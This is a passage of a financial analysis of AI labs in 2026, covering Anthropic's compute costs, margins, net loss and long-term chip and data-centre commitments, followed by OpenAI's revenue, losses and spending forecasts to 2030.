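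Anthropic can't raise the ratio by relabelling serving compute as research, because the total includes both. But a lab could raise it for a few quarters by cutting research. Anthropic's ratio is also higher because it counts sales through cloud partners gross rather than net.

### Why compute outgrew revenue in the third quarter

Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute costs by $4.3 billion. That is almost 80 cents of extra compute costs for each extra dollar of revenue, up from about 32 cents in the previous quarter.

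The company blames the $5.0 billion of capacity it rented at short notice, about half of the quarter's compute bill. Makhana Mornings points out that a lab can have customers waiting before the cheaper capacity it has ordered is ready, and must then pay more for other capacity or turn them away.

If Anthropic paid a 50% premium for this short-term capacity, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under multi-year contracts, and compute would have taken 48% of revenue, as in the second quarter. A premium of that size could therefore explain the whole rise. The true effect is probably smaller, because the second quarter's bill may also have included some short-term compute. According to Nolan, Anthropic expects to replace this capacity with cheaper sites of its own as they open. If it does and compute's share of revenue still doesn't fall back, the likelier explanation is that each dollar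 of sales now needs more compute, or that research is growing faster than sales.

### How much of the compute serves customers

Less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, according to an estimate Downing took from the prospectus. That puts serving compute at no more than about $3.0 billion and the serving margin at 82% or higher. The remaining $6 billion or more went mostly on R&D.

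Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* has a higher margin in its title, which matches the gross margin for the half-year. Anthropic booked $16.3 billion of revenue and $2.4 billion of cost of revenue, the cost of delivering the product, which leaves a margin of 85%. The $2.4 billion is 27% of the compute bill, which also fits Downing's "less than a third". Cost of revenue at software companies usually includes customer support and payment fees as well as computing. If Anthropic's does too, its compute for paying customers cost somewhat less than $2.4 billion.

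The 85% figure leaves out all R&D, including the compute for training new models. It also leaves out any cost of serving customers that Anthropic books under another heading, and two such costs could be large.

**Cloud partners' cuts.** If Anthropic books its partners' cuts as a selling cost, its gross margin does not reflect them. If a quarter of first-half revenue came through partners, and they kept half of the gross margin on those sales (the share in the press report that Epoch AI cites), they would have received about $1.7 billion. After paying them and its cost of revenue, Anthropic would have kept $12.2 billion, or 75% of its reported revenue. Under the net method, which subtracts the partners' cuts from revenue, the same $12.2 billion would be 84% of $14.6 billion, and the compute efficiency ratio for the half-year would drop from 1.8 to 1.6.

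Labs can treat the compute for free users as a marketing cost. Serving these users roughly halved OpenAI's margin in late 2025. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses that pay by use, so free users probably reduce its margin less.

Neither cost can change the answer much. Anthropic's operating costs for the half-year came to $17.0 billion, made up as follows.

| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
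|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Cost of revenue | −2.4 |
| Research and development | −9.7 |
| Everything else: sales, marketing, administration | −4.9 |
| Operating result | −0.7 |

The R&D figure comes from Kahn, who describes it as spending on compute and infrastructure. That can't be right, because it is more than Anthropic's whole compute bill. It is probably all R&D spending, including researchers' pay. The last cost is what remains after subtracting the others.

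These figures must include partners' cuts and the cost of serving free users. If those aren't in cost of revenue, they are most likely in the $4.9 billion. Even if Anthropic had spent all of that $4.9 billion, including office rent and legal fees, on delivering Claude to customers, it would have kept $9.0 billion, or 55% of revenue.

Serving customers is clearly profitable for Anthropic, and it probably was even in the expensive third quarter, when revenue exceeded the whole compute bill by $7.1 billion. If all the compute that quarter had been used to serve customers and none for research, the serving margin would have been 42%.

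Anthropic's gross margin was only about 12% as recently as the first half of 2025. Kahn reports that cost of revenue rose by 135% in a year, which implies that it was about $1.0 billion in that half, against revenue of $1.16 billion. Some of the improvement since then could be due to how Anthropic divides the cost of shared chips between serving and research. But the compute efficiency ratio, which this division doesn't affect, more than tripled over the same period, so most of the improvement is real.

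### The $80.7 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was about five times its revenue. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion by issuing notes that the lender can exchange for 10 million shares instead of being repaid. At $100 a share, those shares are worth the $1 billion lent. If investors come to value the company more highly and the share price rises to $300, the notes are worth $3 billion. A company that carries such notes at market value must record the $2 billion increase as a loss, even though it has paid no cash, and a higher share price would make the loss larger.

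This happened to Anthropic as its valuation rose, and it accounts for most of the $72.4 billion of revaluation losses in the half-year. Anthropic had a further net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter, of which 정 attributes $21.9 billion to the same kind of revaluation. That brought the net loss for the nine months to $104 billion.

Existing shareholders bear the real cost of the loss. In the example, they give up shares worth $3 billion for $1 billion of cash. The loss does not affect whether customers' payments cover the cost of new models. Mowshowitz treats the notes as already converted in practice, and a company no longer has to revalue notes once they have become shares.

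### Whether income also pays for the next models

Anthropic had $7.3 billion left in the first half of 2026 after paying for all its compute, including research. Wages, selling costs and other expenses came to slightly more than that, which produced the operating loss. The entire loss came from the first quarter.

In the half-year, Anthropic earned about $1.43 after its cost of revenue for every dollar it spent on R&D. GPT-5 brought in about 40 cents for each dollar of OpenAI's R&D. The GPT-5 calculation compares sales with R&D from the preceding months, whereas Anthropic's uses R&D from the same months as the sales, which is a harder test for a company whose research budget is growing. After Anthropic's other costs are included, the $1.43 falls to 93 cents, so by this measure its income fell just short of paying for the next models.

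Whether the third quarter passes depends on which costs are counted. Anthropic's operating margin was −3%, but its adjusted margin was 15%. The adjusted figure excludes $1.07 billion of pay in shares and $1.96 billion of non-cash charitable charges, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). The charitable charges come from a programme in which Anthropic matches employees' donations.

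The donations can reasonably be left out, since they don't help train or sell a model, though they could recur. But pay in shares is a cost of making models, even though no money leaves the company, because researchers who didn't receive shares would want more cash. Counting the shares but not the donations gives a profit of $1.4 billion for the third quarter, or 8% of revenue. The second quarter's operating margin was also 8%, with nothing left out. On this measure, Anthropic's income paid for its research in both quarters.

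In the first half of the year, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash, $2.3 billion more than its adjusted operating income, and it spent only $482 million on capital assets. Some of the $2.3 billion gap could come from customers paying in advance and from bills Anthropic had not yet paid, and both effects are largest while a company is growing fast. Some could also be interest. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after raising $65 billion in May, and each percentage point of interest on that is worth $1.2 billion a year. Interest counts as operating cash flow, even though the money earning it came from investors.

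Capital expenditure may not stay low either. According to Tully, Anthropic has begun to buy chips for some of the data centres that others run for it.

Anthropic has used little of its investors' money since its founding. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The $10 billion difference would pay for about three months of compute at the latest rate.

Anthropic's revenue has covered the cost of its next models for only two quarters, both unaudited, and with a margin of about 8% after counting share-based pay as a cost. Prices 8% lower in the third quarter, with the same usage, would have eliminated that profit. Anthropic's actual price cuts and discounts reduced what it earned by more than 3%.

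Compute costs could use up the margin faster than price cuts. They grew by 77% in the third quarter, while revenue grew by 47%. Another quarter like that would take them to about 70% of revenue, and even the adjusted margin would drop from 15% to about 3% if other costs kept pace with sales. Anthropic can avoid this by replacing its short-term capacity with cheaper compute, or by letting research grow more slowly than sales. But the cheaper compute comes with long contracts, and by November the company had committed to about $900 billion of future payments under them.

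## Anthropic's contracts: rented clouds, leased chips and fixed payments

Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital assets in the first half of 2026 because other companies buy most of the chips it uses and construct its buildings. In return, it has committed to paying them for years, and by November these commitments totalled about $900.9 billion.

Nearly all of Anthropic's computing contracts are less than a year old. At the end of 2025, the last date with audited accounts, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not begun. By the end of June 2026, the unaudited figures were $265.6 billion and $321.4 billion. Global Data Center Hub reports that contracts signed or amended after June added about $245 billion. These last three amounts add up to about $832 billion, but the total is rough because the categories overlap. Anthropic's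 own count was $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November.

Anthropic signs early because it has to order compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, and because it has run short before. It told investors that customers had consistently wanted more than it could supply, and that it had underestimated its own needs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028.

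The payments run until 2045, but half the money is due before 2031. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including that first year. It has agreed to pay an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030, 1.7 times what it would collect in a year at its third-quarter pace. After 2030 the average drops to about $30 billion a year.

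### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

The table shows the largest contracts. Sean, Zinner and Forlini report all the amounts from the prospectus and its amendments, except the one for Nscale, a British neocloud. Stanciuc (2026) reported that contract in August in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
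| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only for a serious breach by Google | Cloud hosting and TPUs |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only for a serious breach by Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts, on Trainium chips |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Only for a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered | Cloud capacity |
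| Broadcom | About $125.2 billion of rent, before interest | Five-year leases | Fixed term | Leased TPUs |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Nvidia GPUs |
| Nscale | About $45 billion | Six years | Depends on Nscale raising the money to build | Capacity at a campus in West Virginia |
| Google and others | $125 billion to $150 billion (estimate) | 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery and deployment | More TPUs |

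Forlini doesn't say who owns the leased chips, but rent of $25 billion a year is consistent with Broadcom being the owner. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Adding it Up* that Anthropic's contract is worth about 39% of Broadcom's annual revenue, which was roughly $64 billion in its 2025 financial year.

Smaller suppliers include Akamai, with a seven-year deal worth $11.6 billion, and CoreWeave, with a deal reported at $6.8 billion. Volta Infra was a seven-month-old start-up when it signed a $10 billion agreement, according to *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026). Another neocloud, Lambda, has a contract worth at least $34.9 billion.

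The contracts with published amounts total about $630 billion, excluding the later TPUs and assuming that Anthropic keeps the SpaceX capacity for the full term. The rest of the $900.9 billion presumably covers buildings, power, AMD chips, and suppliers that Anthropic has not named.

Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are very hard to leave, and the company's best chance of paying less is if capacity arrives late. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, and Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule.

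Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX, by contrast, are expensive but easy to leave. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year combined. But either Anthropic or SpaceX can give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March, so Anthropic could be out of both by the end of May.

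*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) suggests that Anthropic would drop SpaceX first when cheaper capacity becomes available. Bloomberg has reported that Anthropic is the unnamed customer that paid SpaceX $5.03 billion in the third quarter, though neither company has confirmed this. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the same quarter, so SpaceX may account for nearly all of the costly capacity that pushed Anthropic into an operating loss.

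On 2 November Anthropic put its bill for the coming year at $69.8 billion, which may assume that it leaves both SpaceX agreements as early as it can. Cape Fear Advisors attributes about $45.8 billion of the total to longer-term contracts and $4.3 billion to conditional ones. The remaining $20 billion or so is close to what SpaceX would receive if Anthropic left that early. If the total does assume this, keeping the SpaceX capacity until September 2027 would add at least $12 billion.

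About $213.8 billion of the total, nearly a quarter, is conditional because either someone can already end the contract or the supplier must first find money, a building or a permit. Nscale has promised only its best efforts to raise finance, and $34.9 billion of Lambda's contract lapses if Lambda can't secure a lease on a building. AMD and Anthropic still have to settle prices and financing. Almost all of the conditional money falls due after September 2027. Anthropic may never have to pay some of it, but it would then have to replace the missing compute at whatever the market price is by then.

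### Why the press totals differ

The first version of the prospectus left the total blank, so reporters added up the contracts, but they did not all include the same ones. Two earlier figures came from outside estimates in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* in September and *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* in October.

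| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $517 billion (also given as $518 billion) | September | Compute deals signed over 11 months, estimated by The Information before the prospectus came out |
| $530 billion | October | Data-centre leasing deals, also from The Information |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | 26 October | Forlini: $417 billion of contracts plus the later TPUs |
| $475 billion, or up to $750 billion | 26 October | Kahn: cloud contracts alone, or with leased chips as well |
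| About $800 billion | 29 October | Downing: contracts for TPUs and GPUs, as a round number |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated |

Forlini describes the $417 billion as a single deal that Anthropic signed on 31 December 2025. That can't be right, because Anthropic's commitments on that date totalled only about $105 billion. The figure is more likely the sum of contracts signed since then, which companies list in a note on events after the end of the financial year.

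Kahn's $475 billion includes the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX, even though Anthropic can end that contract early. Adding the $125.2 billion of chip rent and the highest estimate for the later TPUs gives $750 billion.

Another total reported in the press is $630 billion, but it is unclear what it includes. The contracts with published amounts add up to about that much, but this may be a coincidence.

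None of these totals is a good measure of what Anthropic must pay whatever happens. The company's own figure is the most complete, but it includes the conditional contracts. It also doesn't show when the money is due, which matters more to a company trying to avoid running out of cash.

### How Anthropic Direct works

Anthropic wants to rely less on its competitors' clouds. Its alternative, Anthropic Direct, separates the decision to take a building from the decision to fill it with chips. A typical site would go through five steps.

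1. A partner finds land and a supply of power, and Anthropic signs a long lease on the building, sometimes for 20 years and often before construction starts.
2. The partner borrows against Anthropic's promise to pay rent, and builds.
3. Nearer to the opening, Anthropic decides which chips it wants.
4. An investor buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for about five years.
5. An operator installs the chips and runs the site, while Anthropic pays for the building, the chips and the power.

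The companies that own, fund, develop and operate Anthropic's data centres vary by site. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reported that Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, would own and fund some of the new US buildings. According to Cape Fear Advisors, TeraWulf, which runs data centres, has leased out about 401 megawatts in Kentucky for a 20-year term and will hand it over during 2027 and 2028. Fluidstack develops and operates sites for Anthropic. The first Anthropic Direct site opened in 2026.

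The financing vehicle that leases Google's chips to Anthropic is an example of the fourth step. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging the vehicle's debt in June 2026, and the chips were reportedly meant for sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The debt had three layers of about $6 billion, $25 billion and $4.5 billion. Broadcom agreed to support the two safer layers if the chips turned out to be worth less than planned. This made the loan safer for investors, who would otherwise have relied on the resale value of a custom chip and on rent from a young company.

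Anthropic says it aims "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Buildings and power connections take longest to arrange but cost much less than the chips. 22V Research (2026) estimates that a building with power costs about $2 billion a year per gigawatt, while recent contracts for fully equipped capacity cost about $16 billion. Reserving the space first therefore commits Anthropic to much less money at the start. It still has to pay for the chips later, but by then it should know more about demand and about which chips are best.

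The arrangement makes it hard to say whether Anthropic is renting or owning. Like an owner, Anthropic chooses the chips, has the site to itself, and pays for it even if the chips stand idle. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one US data-centre provider's contract to buy power. But it keeps neither the building nor the chips when the leases end, and their owners take most of the risk that the equipment will lose its value sooner than planned.

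Anthropic may move further towards ownership, as it expects capital expenditure and leases to make up a growing share of its compute spending.

### Five-year chips in 20-year buildings

A 20-year contract for a site opening in 2027 would still have 15 years left when the site's first chips went back to their owner.

If Anthropic no longer wanted a site the size of TeraWulf's after five years, it would still owe about $12 billion over the remaining 15 years at 22V Research's rate for a building with power. This figure illustrates the scale and isn't based on TeraWulf's actual rent. The real amount would be higher because payments under some of the contracts rise every year. Finding another tenant could recover much of it, but a lab that wanted to leave would probably do so when other labs were cutting back too.

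If Anthropic stopped paying for its leased chips, their owner could take them back and lease them to someone else. Global Data Center Hub points out that lenders to a gas plant built to supply one campus have no such fallback, so they depend almost entirely on Anthropic being able to keep paying for two decades.

Some planned sites will burn natural gas to make their own electricity, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel with no cap on the cost. Even a large rise in gas prices would add little to the total bill. A 400-megawatt site running around the clock would use about 28 million MMBtu (million British thermal units) of gas a year, assuming a typical efficiency of 8 MMBtu per megawatt-hour. If the price rose from $4 to $12 per MMBtu, the site would cost about $225 million more a year. Equipped capacity of the same size would cost about $6.4 billion a year at recent prices, so tripling the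 gas price would add less than 4% to that, far less than the cost of leaving the chips idle.

Anthropic has also promised to cover any rise in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause, including the cost of new grid equipment. This expense is harder to predict because it depends on how regulators divide grid costs.

The long contracts could prove valuable if power is still scarce in 2032, because a lab with 15 more years of it at an agreed price could install the newest chips while its competitors wait for a connection. A long commitment to buildings is also safer than one to chips, since a better accelerator doesn't make a building obsolete. But Anthropic is still betting that it, or someone willing to take over its lease, will need the space in the 2040s.

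### Suppliers that lend to their customer

Broadcom, Google and Amazon have together offered Anthropic up to $77 billion of further finance, all of it with conditions.

Broadcom offers the most, up to $42 billion in notes in place of chip rent. Rijo reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement.

The full $42 billion would cover about a third of the chip rent. If Anthropic deferred that amount in equal parts over five years and repaid nothing until the end, it would owe about $52 billion, or $58 billion at the higher rate. With well over $100 billion in the bank, it has little reason to borrow at 9%. The notes would be useful mainly if Anthropic ran short of cash, which is also when it would be most likely to pay the higher rate.

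**Google** bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares in 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Part of the $20 billion depends on Anthropic meeting targets for its revenue over the preceding twelve months. Anthropic says it has beaten these targets so far, but if it misses one, Google can delay the money. Anthropic had not used any of the $20 billion by the end of June.

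**Amazon** invested about $5.0 billion in Anthropic in 2026 and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as the two companies reach milestones for new compute capacity. The facility closes 30 months after the listing, so it would close in May 2029. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) gives the larger sum of $20 billion because it includes an option for Amazon to invest another $5 billion.

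Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and convertible notes at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the $110.0 billion minimum that Anthropic has promised to pay under their cloud contract. Contractual caps limit Amazon to 12% of Anthropic and Google to 14.99%, though each can waive its own cap. Amazon's cap prevented it from converting $6.2 billion of old interest-free loans into shares. It still holds those loans and can choose to recover them by deducting from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

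Neither Google's nor Amazon's offer of money would help Anthropic much if it had ordered too much capacity. Under Google's conditions, weak sales could lead Google to delay its payments when Anthropic most needed them, while Google's cloud business continued to bill Anthropic. Amazon's money is available only as Anthropic takes on more compute.

### The November share sale

Anthropic no longer depends on these offers, at least for the next few years. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $91.6 billion, before fees, by selling shares to the public. It also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares, at the same price of $83, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Anthropic puts the total at $117.6 billion.

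Anthropic already had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The sale brought the total to about $250 billion, less fees and any spending since. Before any revenue, that would cover the coming year's committed payments three and a half times, or about 55% of all payments committed through the end of 2030.

Anthropic could probably raise more money by selling shares. They opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2.01 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). At that price, issuing 1% more shares would bring in about $20 billion. But a fall in demand for AI would reduce both Anthropic's revenue and its share price, so it can't count on being able to sell shares at that price if its revenue falls.

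By taking part in the private sale, Google may have reduced the $20 billion it has to offer under its agreement with Anthropic. The agreement cuts that amount by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the listing.

### The case for renting

Speed is the best argument for these contracts. Parekh estimates that opening capacity a month earlier is worth about $1.3 billion. When customers are waiting, a lab that finances and builds its own sites one at a time will lose sales it could have made by renting from many companies at once. Anthropic's high margin on serving customers strengthens this argument, because each month of delay costs it a large profit as well as revenue.

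Renting also let Anthropic grow before it had the money to buy. At the end of 2025 it had never made an operating profit and could hardly have paid for several gigawatts of chips and buildings. This argument for renting is weaker after the listing. A company with $250 billion can afford to buy much of its own equipment, and whether it should depends on how much profit the companies it rents from are making.

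Minimum payments limit how much Anthropic gains from its choice of chips. It has spent years on software that lets it run Claude on four families of chips: Trainium, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It can send each job to the hardware that does it most cheaply, and a supplier that raises its prices risks losing future orders. But if Anthropic moves work from Trainium to a cheaper chip, it still owes Amazon the minimum payments. 22V Research expects custom chips from Broadcom to make up more than 70% of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade, which would leave it relying heavily on one designer. Anthropic has the most freedom to choose chips for the buildings it has leased but not yet filled.

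### The case against

Fixed costs are the main objection. Anthropic is locked into most of its supply contracts, even though most of its customers can leave at short notice. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company planned its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible, so that it could still pay its suppliers if demand was weaker than expected. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic has since added about $800 billion of commitments. Its forecasts have presumably risen too, but outsiders can't check whether the new contracts follow the same rule.

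Much of this obligation is hard to see in the accounts. The European Central Bank estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of commitments outside their balance sheets in the second quarter of 2026, and warned that these can act like debt. Investors would be more alarmed by a lab that had borrowed $900 billion to buy data centres than by one that had promised to pay the same amount in rent. The difference in risk is smaller than that reaction would suggest, although a conditional contract, unlike a loan, can lapse.

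Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX supply Anthropic but also compete with it, since they all have their own AI models. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud providers could put their own needs first or learn about its plans from its orders. A contract protects Anthropic against some of this, but it doesn't guarantee good terms in the next one.

Anthropic matters much less to the largest clouds than to the small ones. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's annual spending with each supplier equals about 4% of Alphabet's revenue, 2% of Microsoft's and 1.5% of Amazon's, compared with 63% of SpaceX's and 23 times Nscale's. The big clouds could quite easily survive losing Anthropic, but Nscale might not. This gives Anthropic some bargaining power, but it also leaves Anthropic exposed if a small supplier can't raise the money to build.

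SpaceX could end its agreements with Anthropic in the spring of 2027, before most of the conditional capacity is due. This seems unlikely while the chips have no better use, because SpaceX would lose a very large customer. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, but the contract was then worth $1.25 billion a month, and Anthropic expects to be paying about two and a half times as much by December.

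The last objection is that the funding is circular, because a supplier invests in Anthropic, Anthropic spends the money on that supplier's chips, and the supplier reports higher sales and a gain on its Anthropic shares. The sums are large enough to take this seriously. Google, Amazon and the buyers in the private sale put about $41 billion into Anthropic in 2026, more than twice the $18.8 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months.

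But customers' money has been enough to pay for Anthropic's compute so far. Its revenue over those nine months was 1.8 times its compute bill. *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun*, an essay by saanyaojha, makes the same case using evidence of demand. Usage grew 80-fold in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic was limiting how much customers could use Claude Code because it was short of chips, which it would not have needed to do without real demand. Some of the revenue comes from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which buy Claude for their own staff and products, but they would have to account for nearly half of it before other customers' payments fell short of the compute bill.

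The circle is more worrying because Anthropic and its suppliers could lose money together. Anthropic's minimum commitment makes up about 19% of the $578 billion in future business that Amazon's cloud division has under contract. If Anthropic's growth disappointed, Amazon could lose some of those sales and much of the value of its stake at the same time, which would make it less willing to invest more. Google would be in a similar position. Anthropic's suppliers are a good source of money while it is growing quickly, but it would be unwise to rely on them if growth slows.

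## OpenAI: large losses, leased campuses and a plan to build

OpenAI is a private company and does not publish accounts. Some of the results and forecasts it shares with investors reach journalists, so the figures for its revenue, losses and plans are unaudited press reports unless stated otherwise. A prospectus like Anthropic's may be some way off. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026 but then delayed it until at least 2027, according to *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026). The official reason was public concern about the risks of AI, but some investors said there were also doubts about how the stock market would value a company that was still losing money.

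### Revenue and losses in 2026

OpenAI had about $10.0 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, Dina reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, or $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Costs | Costs per dollar of revenue |
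|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $16.8 billion | about $2.50 |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | $20.9 billion | about $2.09 |

These costs leave out share-based pay, which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With it included, OpenAI lost $13.5 billion and spent about $2.35 per dollar of revenue.

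OpenAI's loss grew by $0.8 billion in one quarter but fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion and costs by $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. OpenAI had been spending $2.50 per dollar of revenue, so the loss fell as a percentage. It will shrink in dollars only once each extra dollar of revenue adds less than a dollar of costs.

If revenue and costs kept growing at the third quarter's rates (49% and 24%), OpenAI would break even in about four quarters. Its quarterly revenue would then be almost $50 billion, as much as it would make in a year at its September pace. This looked unlikely by the end of November. OpenAI's run-rate revenue was still about $50 billion, almost unchanged in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), although the company says it is "rapidly growing". At a flat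 pace, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $12.5 billion, still more than in the third quarter because sales were higher in September than in July and August. Revenue for 2026 would then be about $35 billion, just short of the $36 billion OpenAI had forecast.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that enterprise sales doubled in the third quarter and now bring in more than half of revenue. On those figures, they account for at least three-quarters of the quarter's growth. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is about 2% of run-rate revenue.

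### Why $70 billion became $50 billion

At the end of September, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. In October, Mills corrected the figure to $50 billion, but only because partner sales were now counted net instead of gross, so OpenAI had not lost any sales.

Counting partner sales in full raised OpenAI's run rate by 40%. If the same increase applied to the whole third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would have been about $14 billion instead of $10 billion, compared with $17 billion at Anthropic. By this rough estimate, more than half of the revenue gap could come from differences in accounting.

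The difference in accounting methods doesn't explain the gap in profit between OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the gross method, OpenAI would add its partners' cuts to both revenue and costs, so it would still lose $10.9 billion, but its costs per dollar of revenue would fall from $2.09 to about $1.78. Anthropic's figure for the same quarter, also before pay in shares, was 85 cents. The loss in dollars is therefore a safer basis for comparison than any percentage of revenue.

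### Does serving pay, and does it pay for the next models?

Press reports in February 2026 put OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 at 33%, down from 40% in 2024. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a similar margin, about 30%, for the months when GPT-5 was the main model.

In 2025, OpenAI spent about $8.3 billion on R&D compute. Serving compute cost about $9 billion, if it took the same share of OpenAI's roughly $13 billion in revenue all year as Sevilla and colleagues estimated for the last months. In 2024, OpenAI spent almost three times as much on R&D compute as on serving.

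If OpenAI divides the roughly $50 billion of compute it committed to for 2026 the same way as in 2025, serving will take about $26 billion. With revenue of $35 billion, that would leave a serving margin of about 25%. This estimate is rough and could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI has cut its prices sharply to compete with Anthropic and with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A 20% price cut reduces a 33% margin to about 16% if costs stay the same. But newer chips and software make each answer cheaper, and businesses that pay for what they use are replacing free users as the main source of growth.

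Serving customers is therefore probably profitable for OpenAI, though much less so than for Anthropic. That profit is also less certain, because OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 is probably larger than its revenue, whereas Anthropic's bill is smaller than its revenue.

OpenAI's income in the third quarter didn't cover the cost of developing its next models, regardless of the split. Revenue covered less than half of the company's total costs, and investors paid for the rest, including most of the research.

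### What OpenAI expects to spend by 2030

In a July 2026 presentation to investors, OpenAI forecast that it would spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure by 2030, up from the figure of around $600 billion it gave in February (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

| OpenAI's July forecast | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue in 2026 | $36 billion |
| Revenue in 2030 | $350 billion |
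| Total revenue, 2026 to 2030 | about $840 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure by 2030 | about $856 billion |
| Free cash flow, 2026 to 2030 | −$278 billion |

OpenAI forecasts that its revenue over five years will fall $16 billion short of its compute costs. The forecast ratio of revenue to compute costs is 0.98, compared with about 1.7 at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Even if OpenAI meets its forecast, it would need outside money to cover the shortfall and nearly all of its wages, marketing and other costs.

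The revenue forecast is also ambitious, since revenue would have to grow about 77% a year to rise from $36 billion to $350 billion in four years. Steady growth at that rate would bring in only $760 billion over the five years, $80 billion less than OpenAI expects, so the company must be counting on faster growth in the early years. The run rate was flat in October and November 2026, which is a poor start, though two months is a short time.

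OpenAI expected to use slightly less cash than the $305 billion it had forecast in May. 鲍 reads this as a sign that sales were going better than expected, but the cash forecast depends on the same revenue growth.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and expects it to last until at least 2028. If it uses $278 billion in the five years, it must raise about $156 billion more, less whatever cash it already had. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had completed the first $11 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Raising $156 billion at that valuation would give new investors about 11% of the company. Existing shareholders could accept that, but the valuation depends on investors continuing to believe in the company's growth.

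### From Microsoft's cloud to Stargate

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and was its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. This gave OpenAI access to data centres it could not have financed on its own, but it could grow only as fast as Microsoft was willing to build.

Even so, OpenAI's compute capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026).

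In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate with Oracle, the Emirati investor MGX and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. They planned to spend $500 billion on US data centres over four years. OpenAI originally intended to build some of the sites itself. Its staff looked across the United States for places that could each supply 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts, and executives discussed a separate company that would construct the buildings and lease them to OpenAI.

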